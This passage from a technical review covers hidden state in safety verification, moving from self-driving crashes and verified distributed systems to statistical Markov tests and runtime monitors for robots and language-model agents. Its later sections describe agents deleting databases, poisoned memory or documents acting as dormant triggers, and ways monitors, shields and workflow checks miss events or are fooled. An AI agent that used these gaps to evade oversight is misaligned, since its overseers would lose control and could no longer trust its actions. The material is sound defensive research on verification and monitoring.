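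Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the US road-safety regulator's closing summary of its investigation, quotes the company as saying that a car with the update would have remained stationary in this collision. This statement is evidence about one known sequence of events and gives little indication of how the updated software would handle a different one.

### Sixteen bugs around three verified systems

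A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and the copies have to stay consistent even when a server crashes or a message arrives late. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three such systems with computer-checked proofs. The proofs are about ordinary program code rather than learned policies and involve no probabilities, but like proofs about an MDP, they hold only under assumptions about the system's surroundings.

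The group read the code and specifications and wrote test cases. They also ran the servers with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and produced operating system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the other two for it. Over more than eight months, they found 16 bugs, nearly all of which the developers confirmed or fixed.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
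|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and operating system | 11 | A repeated message overwrote newer data in Chapar |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require each request to take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An IronFleet tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

(One passage in the paper speaks of four bugs in the tools, but it describes only three.)

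The Chapar bug arose because the verified algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the servers communicated over UDP, which can lose a message or deliver it twice. If an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again. A user could then read a reply to a request and later find that the request had disappeared. The proof was correct for its model, which excluded a transition that the real network allowed.

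A bug in Verdi crashed the leading server if another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. While listing the missing entries, the leading server ran out of space on the stack, a type of working memory. The faulty function was generated from verified code, but the proof left out one variable, the amount of memory the function would use.

Fonseca and colleagues disabled IronFleet's protection against duplicate requests by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that their definition of correctness did not include this protection. Both sides agreed on what the proof covered, but a user could still have wrongly assumed that it covered duplicate requests. A safety engineer who forgets to mark a dangerous state as unsafe leaves the same kind of gap in a specification.

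The tool failure is the most worrying example, because it could make an unproved program appear verified. The IronFleet package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on startup. A second tool misread the resulting message and reported that the program had passed, as it would have even for a program that asserted a falsehood.

The group searched specifically for protocol bugs in the three verified systems and found none, which is good evidence that the proofs worked within their limits. In a one-year sample of bug reports from four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They caution against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. The verified systems were also research prototypes, and the search concentrated on their source code, so it may have missed bugs elsewhere.

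The faults were mostly in interface components, typically only a few hundred lines long. A toolkit that tested these components, the specifications and the verification tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. This is encouraging for server software, where an engineer can list most of the ways a network can fail, such as losing, repeating, delaying or reordering messages, but nobody has a comparably short list of what can go wrong on a city street.

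### What the cases leave open

Investigators examined the Tempe and San Francisco collisions because people were seriously harmed, so the cases show that such faults occur but not how often. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the software probably discarded the history of many objects on those drives without consequence. To estimate the risk from the tracking rule, an engineer would need to know how often it discarded useful information and how often that led to danger.

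The regulator's figures for Cruise come closer to such a count. NHTSA analysed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of these ended in a collision with a pedestrian, and three caused an injury. These figures do not give a collision rate, because Cruise selected the reports, which omit some encounters that passed without incident. The number of injuries also depends on the source. Quinn Emanuel's review, citing a company blog post, calls the October collision the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of driving.

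The same measurements can support different conclusions about an accident's cause. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided the woman only by starting to brake at least 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane. It sent the braking command 0.25 seconds before contact. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a human driver would probably not have avoided it either. Koopman cites the same calculation as evidence that the taxi could have stopped in time if it had responded immediately.

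Who paid for an investigation also matters. Koopman recommends assuming that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors, and that the firm's report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

After almost any accident, an investigator can name something that the machine failed to represent, so finding such a variable is weak evidence that it was decisive. A more useful question is whether the engineers could have named it beforehand. Uber's engineers could have, since the company trained its operators to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. At Cruise, according to Koopman, staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact. A general check on the car's wheels, which nobody had designed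 to detect a person, finally stopped it.

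## Detecting hidden state from data and at run time

Engineers can detect hidden state indirectly by checking whether recorded data or the running machine match the model's predictions, as with the wheel check on the Cruise taxi. Such a check doesn't require labels for an already suspected variable, unlike the mutual-information measure for the wax and rice experiments.

### Testing whether the past still matters

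If a model's state is complete, earlier observations should not help predict the next one. In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) developed what they believe is the first valid statistical test of this condition for sequential decisions.

1. Train a forward model to predict the next observation from the current observation and action.
2. Train a backward model to predict the previous observation and action from the current ones.
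3. Multiply the two models' errors at each moment and average the products. If the data are Markov, the average should be close to zero, because whatever the present fails to reveal about the past is unrelated to whatever it fails to reveal about the future.
4. Repeat this for 100 random transformations of the data and for longer gaps between past and future. Reject the Markov property if the largest average exceeds a threshold that Markov data would rarely reach.

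The transformations let the test detect a change anywhere in the distribution of the next observation, even if its mean stays the same. The expected average is zero for Markov data if either of the two models is correct.

Shi and colleagues applied the test to hourly records of six people with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks. It clearly rejected states that covered one, two or three hours. With four hours, the p-value was 0.068, above their threshold of 0.01, so they chose four hours. With only six patients, this is weak evidence that data more than four hours old don't matter.

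The test was also tried on a puzzle in which a tiger sits behind one of two doors and a listener hears it on the correct side with probability 0.7. If the last two sounds both came from the left, the next one comes from the left with probability 0.64. If the last sound came from the left but the one before it came from the right, the probability is only 0.50. The next sound therefore depends on more than the last one. With the false-alarm rate set to 10%, the test detected this dependence in well over half of the simulated datasets in almost every setting. When the tiger's position was added to the state, the test flagged only about 10% of datasets.

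The tiger never moves during a run, but its position varies between runs. Suppose it had been behind the left door in every recorded run. Every sound would then come from the left with probability 0.7, whatever came before, so the data would be Markov and would correctly pass the test. A policy trained on these data would learn to open the right door immediately, which is disastrous once the tiger is behind that door. Likewise, driving logs from a single summer contain no driving on ice. The test cannot detect a variable that stayed constant throughout data collection, however large the dataset is, so passing it does not show that the state is complete.

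The test can also miss a variable that did vary, such as the persistent brake fault when the logs contain only single attempts.

### A score for the size of the violation

A rejection doesn't indicate how badly the Markov property fails, since a large dataset can expose a trivial violation. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a score from 0 to 1. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Two linear models then try to predict the forest's errors. One receives only the current observation and action, and the other also receives the two previous pairs. If their mean squared errors on later data are E₁ and E₂, the score is

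(E₁ − E₂) / E₁

with negative values set to zero. A score of 0.42 means that including the past removed 42% of the remaining error.

Mysore trained policies for six simulated control tasks with up to three learning algorithms each, which gave 16 combinations. He then added noise to the recorded observations. At each step the noise equalled α times its previous value plus a fresh random term, with α set to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. A useful score should rise with α, because noise with a higher α carries more information from one step to the next. He ran each combination ten times at each value of α, for a total of 960 runs.

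| Task | Numbers per observation | Score rose | Score fell | No clear trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| CartPole | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Hopper | 11 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The score worked in seven combinations and moved in the wrong direction in eight. Mysore attributes the failures to the forest, which can learn the noise pattern itself when observations contain few numbers, leaving nothing for the linear models to detect. This explanation fits Pendulum and HalfCheetah, but not CartPole or Walker2d. Noise without memory may also contribute, because averaging several noisy readings gives a better estimate of the true state. Past readings can therefore be useful even at α = 0, so the score need not start at zero.

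The missed cases could still be harmful. When Mysore trained new policies with the noise present, one Hopper policy's reward fell from 2,574 to 432, although the score for that combination had fallen as α rose. Reward dropped significantly in 13 of the 16 combinations. Stronger noise explains part of the drop, since the noise variance at α = 0.9 is about five times that at α = 0.

In a separate CartPole experiment, Mysore hid the two velocities from the policy. The score was 0.42 on data from a trained policy but only 0.002 on data from a random one, so an engineer should compute the score on data from the policy that will be deployed. The higher score was a useful warning here, because a policy that also received the two previous observations recovered the full reward of 500, while one without them earned 43.

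The score has no proved error rates, so a low value cannot support a safety claim. It could still catch careless modelling, which is common in at least one field. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. They found modelling errors, a category that includes violations of the Markov property, in 23 of the papers.

### Combining monitors of a proof's assumptions

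Offline tests can't cover changes that happen after deployment. To detect these, an engineer can add an assumption monitor, which checks at run time whether a proof's assumptions still hold. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, proposed turning those assumptions into guards that trigger a fail-safe action when an input violates them.

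Some assumptions can't be observed directly, so a monitor can only estimate how likely they are to hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) shows how to combine these estimates. If a proof needs two assumptions and their monitors report confidences M₁ and M₂, the combined confidence is the product, M₁ × M₂. For example, confidences of 0.95 and 0.9 give 0.855.

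The product is an estimate, but it also yields a lower bound. Suppose that, at every confidence level, the first monitor's reports differ from the true probability by at most e₁ and the second's by at most e₂. If the product is x, each monitor's confidence must be at least x, because neither factor exceeds 1. The probability that both assumptions hold is then at least

(x − e₁) × (x − e₂)

as long as x is larger than both errors. With x = 0.855 and errors of at most 0.05, the bound is about 0.65. Since the proof guarantees safety whenever its assumptions hold, the system is safe with at least this probability.

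The theorem covers only two assumptions. It requires that, once the product is known, learning that one assumption holds does not change the probability of the other. Each monitor's output must also contain everything the product reveals about that monitor's assumption. The error limits e₁ and e₂ come from calibration data, so they may fail in conditions those data did not include.

The independence condition matters most for backup systems. Suppose two sensors each work in 90% of runs and fail only when fog disables both. If the proof needs both sensors to work, assuming independence gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, a safe underestimate of the true 0.9. If the proof needs at least one to work, assuming independence gives 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.99, which overstates the true probability of 0.9.

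Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a car that must gather speed to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle that must stay 10 to 50 metres from a pipeline. For each system, one monitor estimated whether the system had started in, or was still in, the region covered by the proof. The other checked whether recent observations fitted the model of the system's motion. In the table, "ranking" is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen safe case a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. "Error" is the average gap between confidence and the actual frequency of safe outcomes.

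| Monitor | Car: ranking | Car: error | Vehicle: ranking | Vehicle: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region only | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Motion only | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

The product was clearly better for the car and slightly better for the vehicle, but it still overstated the chance of safety by up to about 0.18 on both systems. A more cautious calibration removed the overstatement for the vehicle but raised the average error there to 0.31, and it barely helped for the car. The tests also favoured the method, because they introduced the kinds of violations that the monitors were built to detect, such as a steeper hill or a stuck fin.

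### Betting against a certificate

Two papers from October 2026 monitor a consequence of the assumptions rather than the assumptions. Both start from a certificate, a function that assigns a number to each state and whose expected value must never rise from one step to the next, or must fall by a set amount at each step. One type, the barrier certificate, is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If it starts at 0.02 and its expected value never rises, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.02.

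*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) uses a betting game to test whether a certificate's expected value behaves as the proof requires. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at each step that the requirement fails. As long as the requirement holds, no betting strategy can increase the expected wealth, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Raising the alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most 5%, however long the run lasts.

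In one example, a robot moves 0.01 units towards its target with probability 3/4 at each step and slips back the same distance with probability 1/4. The certificate is the distance to the target, which falls by 0.005 per step on average. If the monitor bets all its wealth, each slip multiplies that wealth by 1.75 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.75, so the expected wealth stays the same.

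On a slope that raises the slip probability to 1/2, this strategy typically takes about 22 steps to reach 20. If the probability rises only to 0.3, even the best fixed stake takes about 470 steps. Even if the robot slips every time, the alarm takes six steps. The theorem limits false alarms but not missed or late ones, so the monitor offers little protection against a danger that develops within a few steps.

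The method works without anyone knowing why the robot slips, because ice, a worn tyre and an unmodelled slope all produce the same evidence. However, the monitor must observe the state correctly. If a reflected laser ray makes a wall look farther away than it is, the monitor computes the certificate from the wrong distance and may find nothing unusual.

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to barriers learned from data. Their false-alarm limit applies to each episode, so a 5% limit permits an average of up to 50 false alarms in 1,000 episodes. They stress that an alarm is evidence against the certificate and does not predict that the system is about to become unsafe. When they connected the monitor to a predefined intervention on a robot policy that acts on images and instructions, fewer runs became unsafe,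 and the checks added 0.43 milliseconds per step.

### Unrecorded causes in past decisions

A hospital may want to use existing records to estimate the death rate under a new treatment policy before deploying it. This is called off-policy evaluation, because the records come from decisions made under a different policy. The estimate can be wrong if doctors acted on unrecorded information that also affected the outcome. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and so the start of antibiotics.

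In an invented example, half of 1,200 sepsis patients have unrecorded heart failure. Those patients die with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.1, regardless of when they receive antibiotics.

| Patients | Treated at once | Deaths | Treated later | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without heart failure | 400 | 40 | 200 | 20 |
| With heart failure | 200 | 80 | 400 | 160 |
| All | 600 | 120 (20%) | 600 | 180 (30%) |

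Based on the records, treating everyone at once would result in a death rate of 20%, but the true rate is 25% under either policy. If the safety limit were 22%, the hospital would wrongly approve the new policy. An MDP whose transition probabilities come from such records contains the same error before any model checking begins.

The bias grows quickly when the same hidden cause affects several decisions. If doctors make five such decisions independently, each with the same tendency, patients without heart failure are 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as patients with it to receive the treatment every time. The estimated death rate for a policy that always treats is then about 11%, less than half the true rate. Namkoong and colleagues use a similar calculation to show that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

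Sensitivity analysis replaces the single estimate with a range. It assumes a limit, Γ, on the factor by which the hidden cause can change the odds of a doctor's decision. In the example, the odds of immediate treatment are 2 to 1 without heart failure and 1 to 2 with it, so the true Γ is 4. If there is no hidden cause, Γ is 1.

The worst case for treating everyone at once depends on the 600 patients who were treated later. Had they been treated at once, their odds of dying would have been at most Γ times the odds for the patients who were. Those patients' odds were 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so with Γ = 4 the odds for the 600 would have been at most 1, a death rate of 50%. Averaging this with the observed 20% gives a worst-case death rate of 35%.

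| Assumed limit Γ | Death rate if all are treated at once | Death rate if all are treated later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 1.7 | 16–25% | 25–36% |
| 4 | 13–35% | 20–47% |
| none | 10–60% | 15–65% |

The apparent benefit of early treatment holds only up to a Γ of about 1.7, and compliance with the 22% limit holds only up to about 1.26. Nobody can determine the true Γ from the records, so Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the doctors who made the decisions how strongly unrecorded factors could have influenced their choices.

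For longer treatments, their method assumes that the hidden cause affects one known decision, such as the first dose of antibiotics. They tested it on a sepsis simulator with 1,440 states and up to five decisions, where early antibiotics did help. With a true Γ of 5, the method could confirm the benefit up to a Γ of 5.6, while a cruder bound could no longer confirm it at 1.75. They found that estimation becomes difficult beyond about ten decisions, and that extending the method to several confounded decisions makes the optimisation problem much harder.

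Later work relaxes these restrictions but can give wide bounds. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), a doctoral thesis, derives bounds for sequential decisions that hold however strong the hidden cause is. According to the thesis, the classic bounds of this kind, which Manski introduced in 1990, can be conservative. The last row of the table uses Manski's approach, and its ranges are too wide to approve or reject either policy. A hospital that needs a narrower range must justify a limit on Γ or run a randomised trial, in which no hidden cause can influence who receives the treatment.

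### What to do when a monitor fires

An alarm helps only if the system can then do something safer. The usual design, known as Simplex, switches from the learned controller to a simpler, verified one. The switch must happen while the verified controller can still avoid harm. In Tempe, the software detected the emergency only after the car could no longer stop in time.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) presents a method that computes which states the system could reach in the near future and activates the fail-safe before the system can leave the region where its certificate is valid. The method relies on a model of the system's motion, so a variable missing from that model can make the fail-safe activate too late.

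On some machines, a run-time monitor has very little time to act. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that switches a walking robot to a balancing policy when a fall seems unavoidable or the prediction is very uncertain. Under the most severe pushes, an average of 0.58 seconds passed between a confident prediction of failure and the robot's torso hitting the ground. The balancing policy reduced falls in the tests, but this result does not prove a bound on its risk.

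Stopping is not always safe either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives examples of a robot that is balancing, supporting a person or holding a hazardous object. The safest fallback therefore depends on the task and sometimes, as with the Cruise taxi, on the variable the system cannot observe.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the fallback. Suppose the proof limits the risk to 0.01 per run when its assumptions hold, and they fail in 5% of runs. The monitor misses or detects too late a fifth of these failures, and it raises a false alarm in 5% of the other runs. If the fallback has a risk of 0.02 whenever it takes over in time, the total risk is at most about

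0.01 + 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.02 ≈ 0.022

The terms cover the original proof, false alarms, missed failures and timely switches. Suppose the violated assumption was that the camera works, and the fallback uses the same camera as the learned controller. If the fallback's risk in those runs is 0.5, the total rises to about 0.041. The 2026 survey *Physical AI* warns that a shared failure of sensing, modelling or timing can undermine both the check on an action and the fallback.

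*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) finds that existing guarantees for Simplex assume the monitor's estimation error is either zero or random. An attacker who controls the monitor's measurements can violate that assumption, and the guarantee may then fail abruptly instead of weakening gradually.

The fallback should therefore depend on as few of the original assumptions as possible. A mechanical brake that engages when power is cut does not need a camera or an estimate of the road's state. Its safety proof still assumes a limit on speed and stopping distance, which ice can also violate. The calculation also requires two numbers that the monitoring theorems do not provide: how often the assumptions fail and how often the monitor misses a failure. An engineer can estimate the miss rate for known faults by injecting them, but not for faults that nobody thought to inject.

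## Studies that verify language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. The model reads a description of a task, chooses an action such as running a command or sending an email, reads the result and chooses again. According to *Sapien* (2026), such agents have emptied users' inboxes and deleted production databases. Attempts to prove properties of these agents differ mainly in what they treat as the state.

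### A language model as a memoryless policy

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, replace the trained network in COOL-MC with a language model. The engineer still writes an MDP. For each reachable state, the tool inserts the state's values into a text prompt, sends the prompt to the model and extracts an action from the answer. If it finds no valid action, it uses a default one or reports an error. It then adds the possible next states to the chain, and Storm computes the risk as usual. Fixed random seeds ensure the same prompt always gets the same answer.

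They tested five open models, small enough to run on a personal computer, on three tasks. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a slippery four-by-four grid with four holes, and only a third of its moves go in the chosen direction. In Taxi, it must not run out of fuel, and in Stock Market, it must not lose all its money and shares. The table gives the probability of failure, with the number of reachable states in brackets.

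| Policy | Taxi | Frozen Lake | Stock Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Network trained by reinforcement learning | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

Mistral never reaches the goal on Frozen Lake, so its zero there is not evidence of a good policy. Its chain has only four states and ten transitions, and the goal is six moves from the start. These counts fit a policy that always answers "up" and slides along the top wall.

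The proof covers the prompt, the model and the program that reads the answers together. The Taxi prompt gives only the car's position and fuel, although the MDP also contains the passenger's location and destination. The result is still exact, as it was for the bridge policy with coarse ratings. Rewording the prompt would create a different policy, which would need a new check.

Gross and colleagues wanted to show that such checks are feasible, and they used small models, so the scores are little evidence about current agents. The fixed seeds are a more lasting limitation, because a deployed model usually picks its words at random, while the chain contains only the answers that the seed produced. Gross and Spieker's method for stochastic policies could handle this, but it needs the probability of each answer, which the software running the models did not provide.

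### What a conversation history adds

In most agents, the model receives the whole conversation so far at every step, including its own earlier actions and their results. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) therefore models an agent as an MDP whose states are interaction histories. No state occurs twice in a run when a history-dependent process is rewritten this way, so the tool can no longer save work by merging states.

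In Frozen Lake, each move has up to three outcomes, so twenty moves can produce up to 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) histories, each with its own prompt. Gemma 3n took roughly 0.2 seconds per state, so the check would take about 20 years instead of three seconds.

Deleting the history makes the check possible again but changes the agent. As *NeSyFS* (2026) notes, many language-model agents use the history as a substitute for the hidden state of their environment. Without the history, an agent can't tell that a command has already failed twice. A proof about the agent without history therefore doesn't cover the original agent.

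As a compromise, an engineer could let the agent carry forward one of, say, 100 fixed notes instead of free text. The agent would then be a finite-state controller, which a model checker can analyze.

### Where software agents meet hidden state

The history is only the part of the past that the agent has recorded. The table gives an invented example of each main kind of hidden state that is outside the history or has been lost from it.

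| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent's memory | A summary of a long conversation drops the instruction not to contact a client. |
| Files that others change | A colleague edits a configuration file after the agent has read it. |
| Effects of tools | A payment request times out, but the bank has already made the transfer. |
| Users' intentions | A user asks for "old records" to be deleted and doesn't mean the ones needed in court. |
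| Other agents | Two agents read the same remaining budget, and each spends all of it. |

Some of these variables would fit into a POMDP. For example, a bank's logs could supply the probability that a timed-out payment went through. It is much harder to find a probability for what a user meant.

Shared memory combines several of these problems. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) points out that memory systems such as MemGPT and its successor Letta let agents edit stored notes but have no explicit rules for simultaneous edits. One agent can therefore overwrite another's note without either noticing.

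An attacker can also create hidden state deliberately. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, lists places where an attack can persist, including an agent's memory, its working files and the index of documents it searches. A poisoned document may do nothing until a particular query retrieves it, which makes it a practical version of the hidden switch that stays off while engineers collect data.

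### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a model of such an environment from recorded runs, since nobody can write down an exact one. It describes each moment by a few predicates, which are statements that are true or false. In its running example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, and the predicates are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed".

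1. Take the predicates from the safety rule, and mark the combinations that count as unsafe.
2. Record runs of the agent and convert every moment into a combination of true and false values. These combinations are the states of a Markov chain.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting.
4. Keep recording until a formula indicates that there are enough data.
5. While the agent runs, look up the probability of staying safe from the current state. If it is below a threshold θ, stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

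If nᵢⱼ of the nᵢ recorded moves from state i led to state j, the estimate in step 3 is

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where kᵢ is the number of transitions from i that the engineer considers possible. Adding 1 to each count keeps a possible transition from getting probability zero merely because no recorded run contains it.

The guarantee concerns the gap between the learned probability of staying safe, P̂, and the true one, P:

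Pr(|P̂ − P| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate is within ten percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. This requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. They also tested a driving system, for which the formula gave an impractically large number of runs, because the car stays in the same abstract state in over 99.9% of steps and tiny errors in the rare transitions have very large effects. For that system, they dropped the added 1 and accepted a narrower guarantee about one safety property, which requires 185 to 1,016 runs.

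The experiments used 30 runs per scenario, too few to certify the learned models, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantee also takes P from an unknown "ground-truth" Markov chain over the abstract states, and more runs would not make the agent such a chain. If the agent is not one, a combination of predicates has no single true risk for the estimate to approach. Wang and colleagues name the Markov assumption as a primary threat to validity and state that the guarantee doesn't cover a poor choice of predicates.

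### Two histories with the same predicates

Suppose the robot leaves the kitchen with the stove on and has a 0.2 probability of returning in each minute. When it has just left, the probability that it will exceed the ten-minute limit is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. After nine minutes away, the probability is 0.8. The predicates are the same at both moments: the stove is on, the robot is away and the limit has not passed.

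Out of 1,000 such absences, about 893 end with the robot's return and 107 with a violation. The learned chain represents every minute of an absence with the same state, so its risk estimate stays at 0.107. With a threshold of θ = 0.7, the monitor raises no alarm until the violation happens.

Adding a counter for the minutes would repair this model, and ProbGuard includes such a countdown for traffic rules with deadlines. The repair is harder if the difference lies in the agent's memory. Suppose the robot's prompt contains the reminder "the stove is on" in 90% of absences, and the robot then exceeds the limit 1% of the time. In the other 10%, a long errand has pushed the reminder out of the prompt, and the robot exceeds the limit 80% of the time. The learned risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.089 in both cases, so even a threshold of 0.9 triggers no warning. More data would not help, because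 0.089 is the correct average over all absences, but the warning should depend on the risk in the current one.

### What ProbGuard achieved

A monitor can be useful without a valid guarantee. In the household experiment, a GPT-4o-mini agent performed simulated tasks from a safety benchmark.

| Response to a predicted risk | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
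| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting eliminated 94% of the unsafe runs but also 82% of the completed tasks. Much of its safety therefore came from stopping nearly everything. Warning the agent was a better compromise. It cut unsafe runs by about 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks, though one run in seven was still unsafe.

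The driving tests used Apollo, a system without a language model. At θ = 0.3, the monitor warned before every violation in seven scenarios and raised no false alarms in six kinds of safe run. The earliest warning came 15.8 seconds before a violation, but in three scenarios the warning came less than a second before. The paper's abstract also mentions warnings up to 38.7 seconds ahead, but those required θ = 0.7, at which the monitor also flagged every safe scenario.

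### Do agents' runs form a Markov chain?

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents a tool, TraceToChain, that fits a Markov chain to agents' runs and then tests the fit. One check compares how long successful runs take in the data and in the chain. The other tests whether the next state is easier to predict from the last two states than from the last one. On 15 simulated datasets where the next state did depend on the last two, the two-state check detected the problem in all 15 and the timing check in none. Together, the checks accepted all 30 simulated datasets that were truly Markov.

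These results show that the tests work on data with a known answer. The paper leaves raw runs from real agent benchmarks to future work. Looking one step further back may also reveal little about a reminder that disappeared fifty steps earlier.

Repeated runs of the same task can also suggest hidden state. If an agent succeeds in 80% of runs and the runs are independent, the probability that five in a row all succeed is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. If the observed rate of five straight successes is 0.6, the runs must share some condition missing from the chain, such as the task's difficulty or the contents of a cache.

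Very coarse states can still be good for prediction. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, define the state as only the agent's last action, so a search at the start of a task and a search after an edit are the same state. Across twelve public datasets, this gave models with 7 to 43 states. Features computed from these models predicted failure well on some datasets, with a ranking score of up to 0.94 (guessing scores 0.5). The last action removed 51% to 68% of the uncertainty about the next one. Part of the remaining uncertainty is chance and part may depend on earlier history, but the percentages don't show how much is due to each.

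### Checking the workflow instead of the model

Some software frameworks require the developer to lay out an agent's work as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a language-model call, a tool call or a human approval, and the edges show which step may follow which. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from four frameworks and checks it before the agent runs.

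The tool represents a rule as a small automaton that changes state as events occur. For the rule "never delete a table", a deletion moves the automaton from a safe state to a violated one. The tool pairs each node of the graph with each state of the automaton, much as one pairs a POMDP with a finite-state controller, and searches for a path to a violation. If there is no such path, no run of the graph can break the rule.

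This proof covers every path the language model could choose, so it assumes nothing about how the model decides. The model's memory, the user's intentions and a poisoned document can all influence the choice of path without invalidating the result. Like a proof that unsafe states are unreachable, it depends on the graph containing every transition that can happen. Xavier and colleagues warn that the guarantee may lapse if the program changes its own graph while running and nobody checks the new one.

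They wrote 18 test workflows with 5 to 12 nodes and planted typical mistakes in some of them. The tool found structural defects in five workflows, such as a branch where a drafted email is never sent, and found that ten had no human approval step. Because they built the collection themselves, these rates don't measure how common such defects are in practice. In one workflow, the search also found a missing review that ten random runs had not exposed. The structural checks took only about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 nodes.

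The check uses only the labels of the steps. It can prove that a review precedes every email, but not that the email goes to the right person. For one framework, the tool identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so an automatic step with a misleading name could count as an approval.

The rules need as much care as the graph. One published example, labelled "deploy approval", requires an approval after each deployment and before the next, so a workflow that deploys software first and gets approval afterwards satisfies it. A separate check can enforce the right order by deleting all human steps from the graph and testing whether the sensitive tool is still reachable.

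Many agents have no fixed workflow. Their graph is a single language-model node with edges to every tool and back. The graph therefore allows tool calls in any order, so a rule such as "no payment before approval" fails the check even if the model would never break it.

### Enforcing rules at run time

For agents without a fixed workflow, a program can check each tool call just before it takes effect. The program is a shield whose state is a record of past events. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) survey 38 studies and call run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules. One system they describe, AgentSpec, prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and needed only milliseconds per rule.

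Many useful rules depend on earlier events. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) observes that the same agent can comply with data-protection law in one dialogue and break it in another, with no change to its code, prompt or model. Its monitor therefore checks the sequence of events instead of single messages. *Sapien* likewise argues that a tight rule must account for what the agent has already done and which data it has seen. A rule might allow emails to outside addresses only until the agent opens a confidential file.

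If the monitor records every relevant event correctly and can block every forbidden call, the rule holds whatever the model has in its memory. The guarantee does not cover changes that the monitor doesn't record. Suppose an agent reads a harmless file, a colleague adds passwords to it, and the agent then emails it. The monitor logs the same events as it would if the file had not changed.

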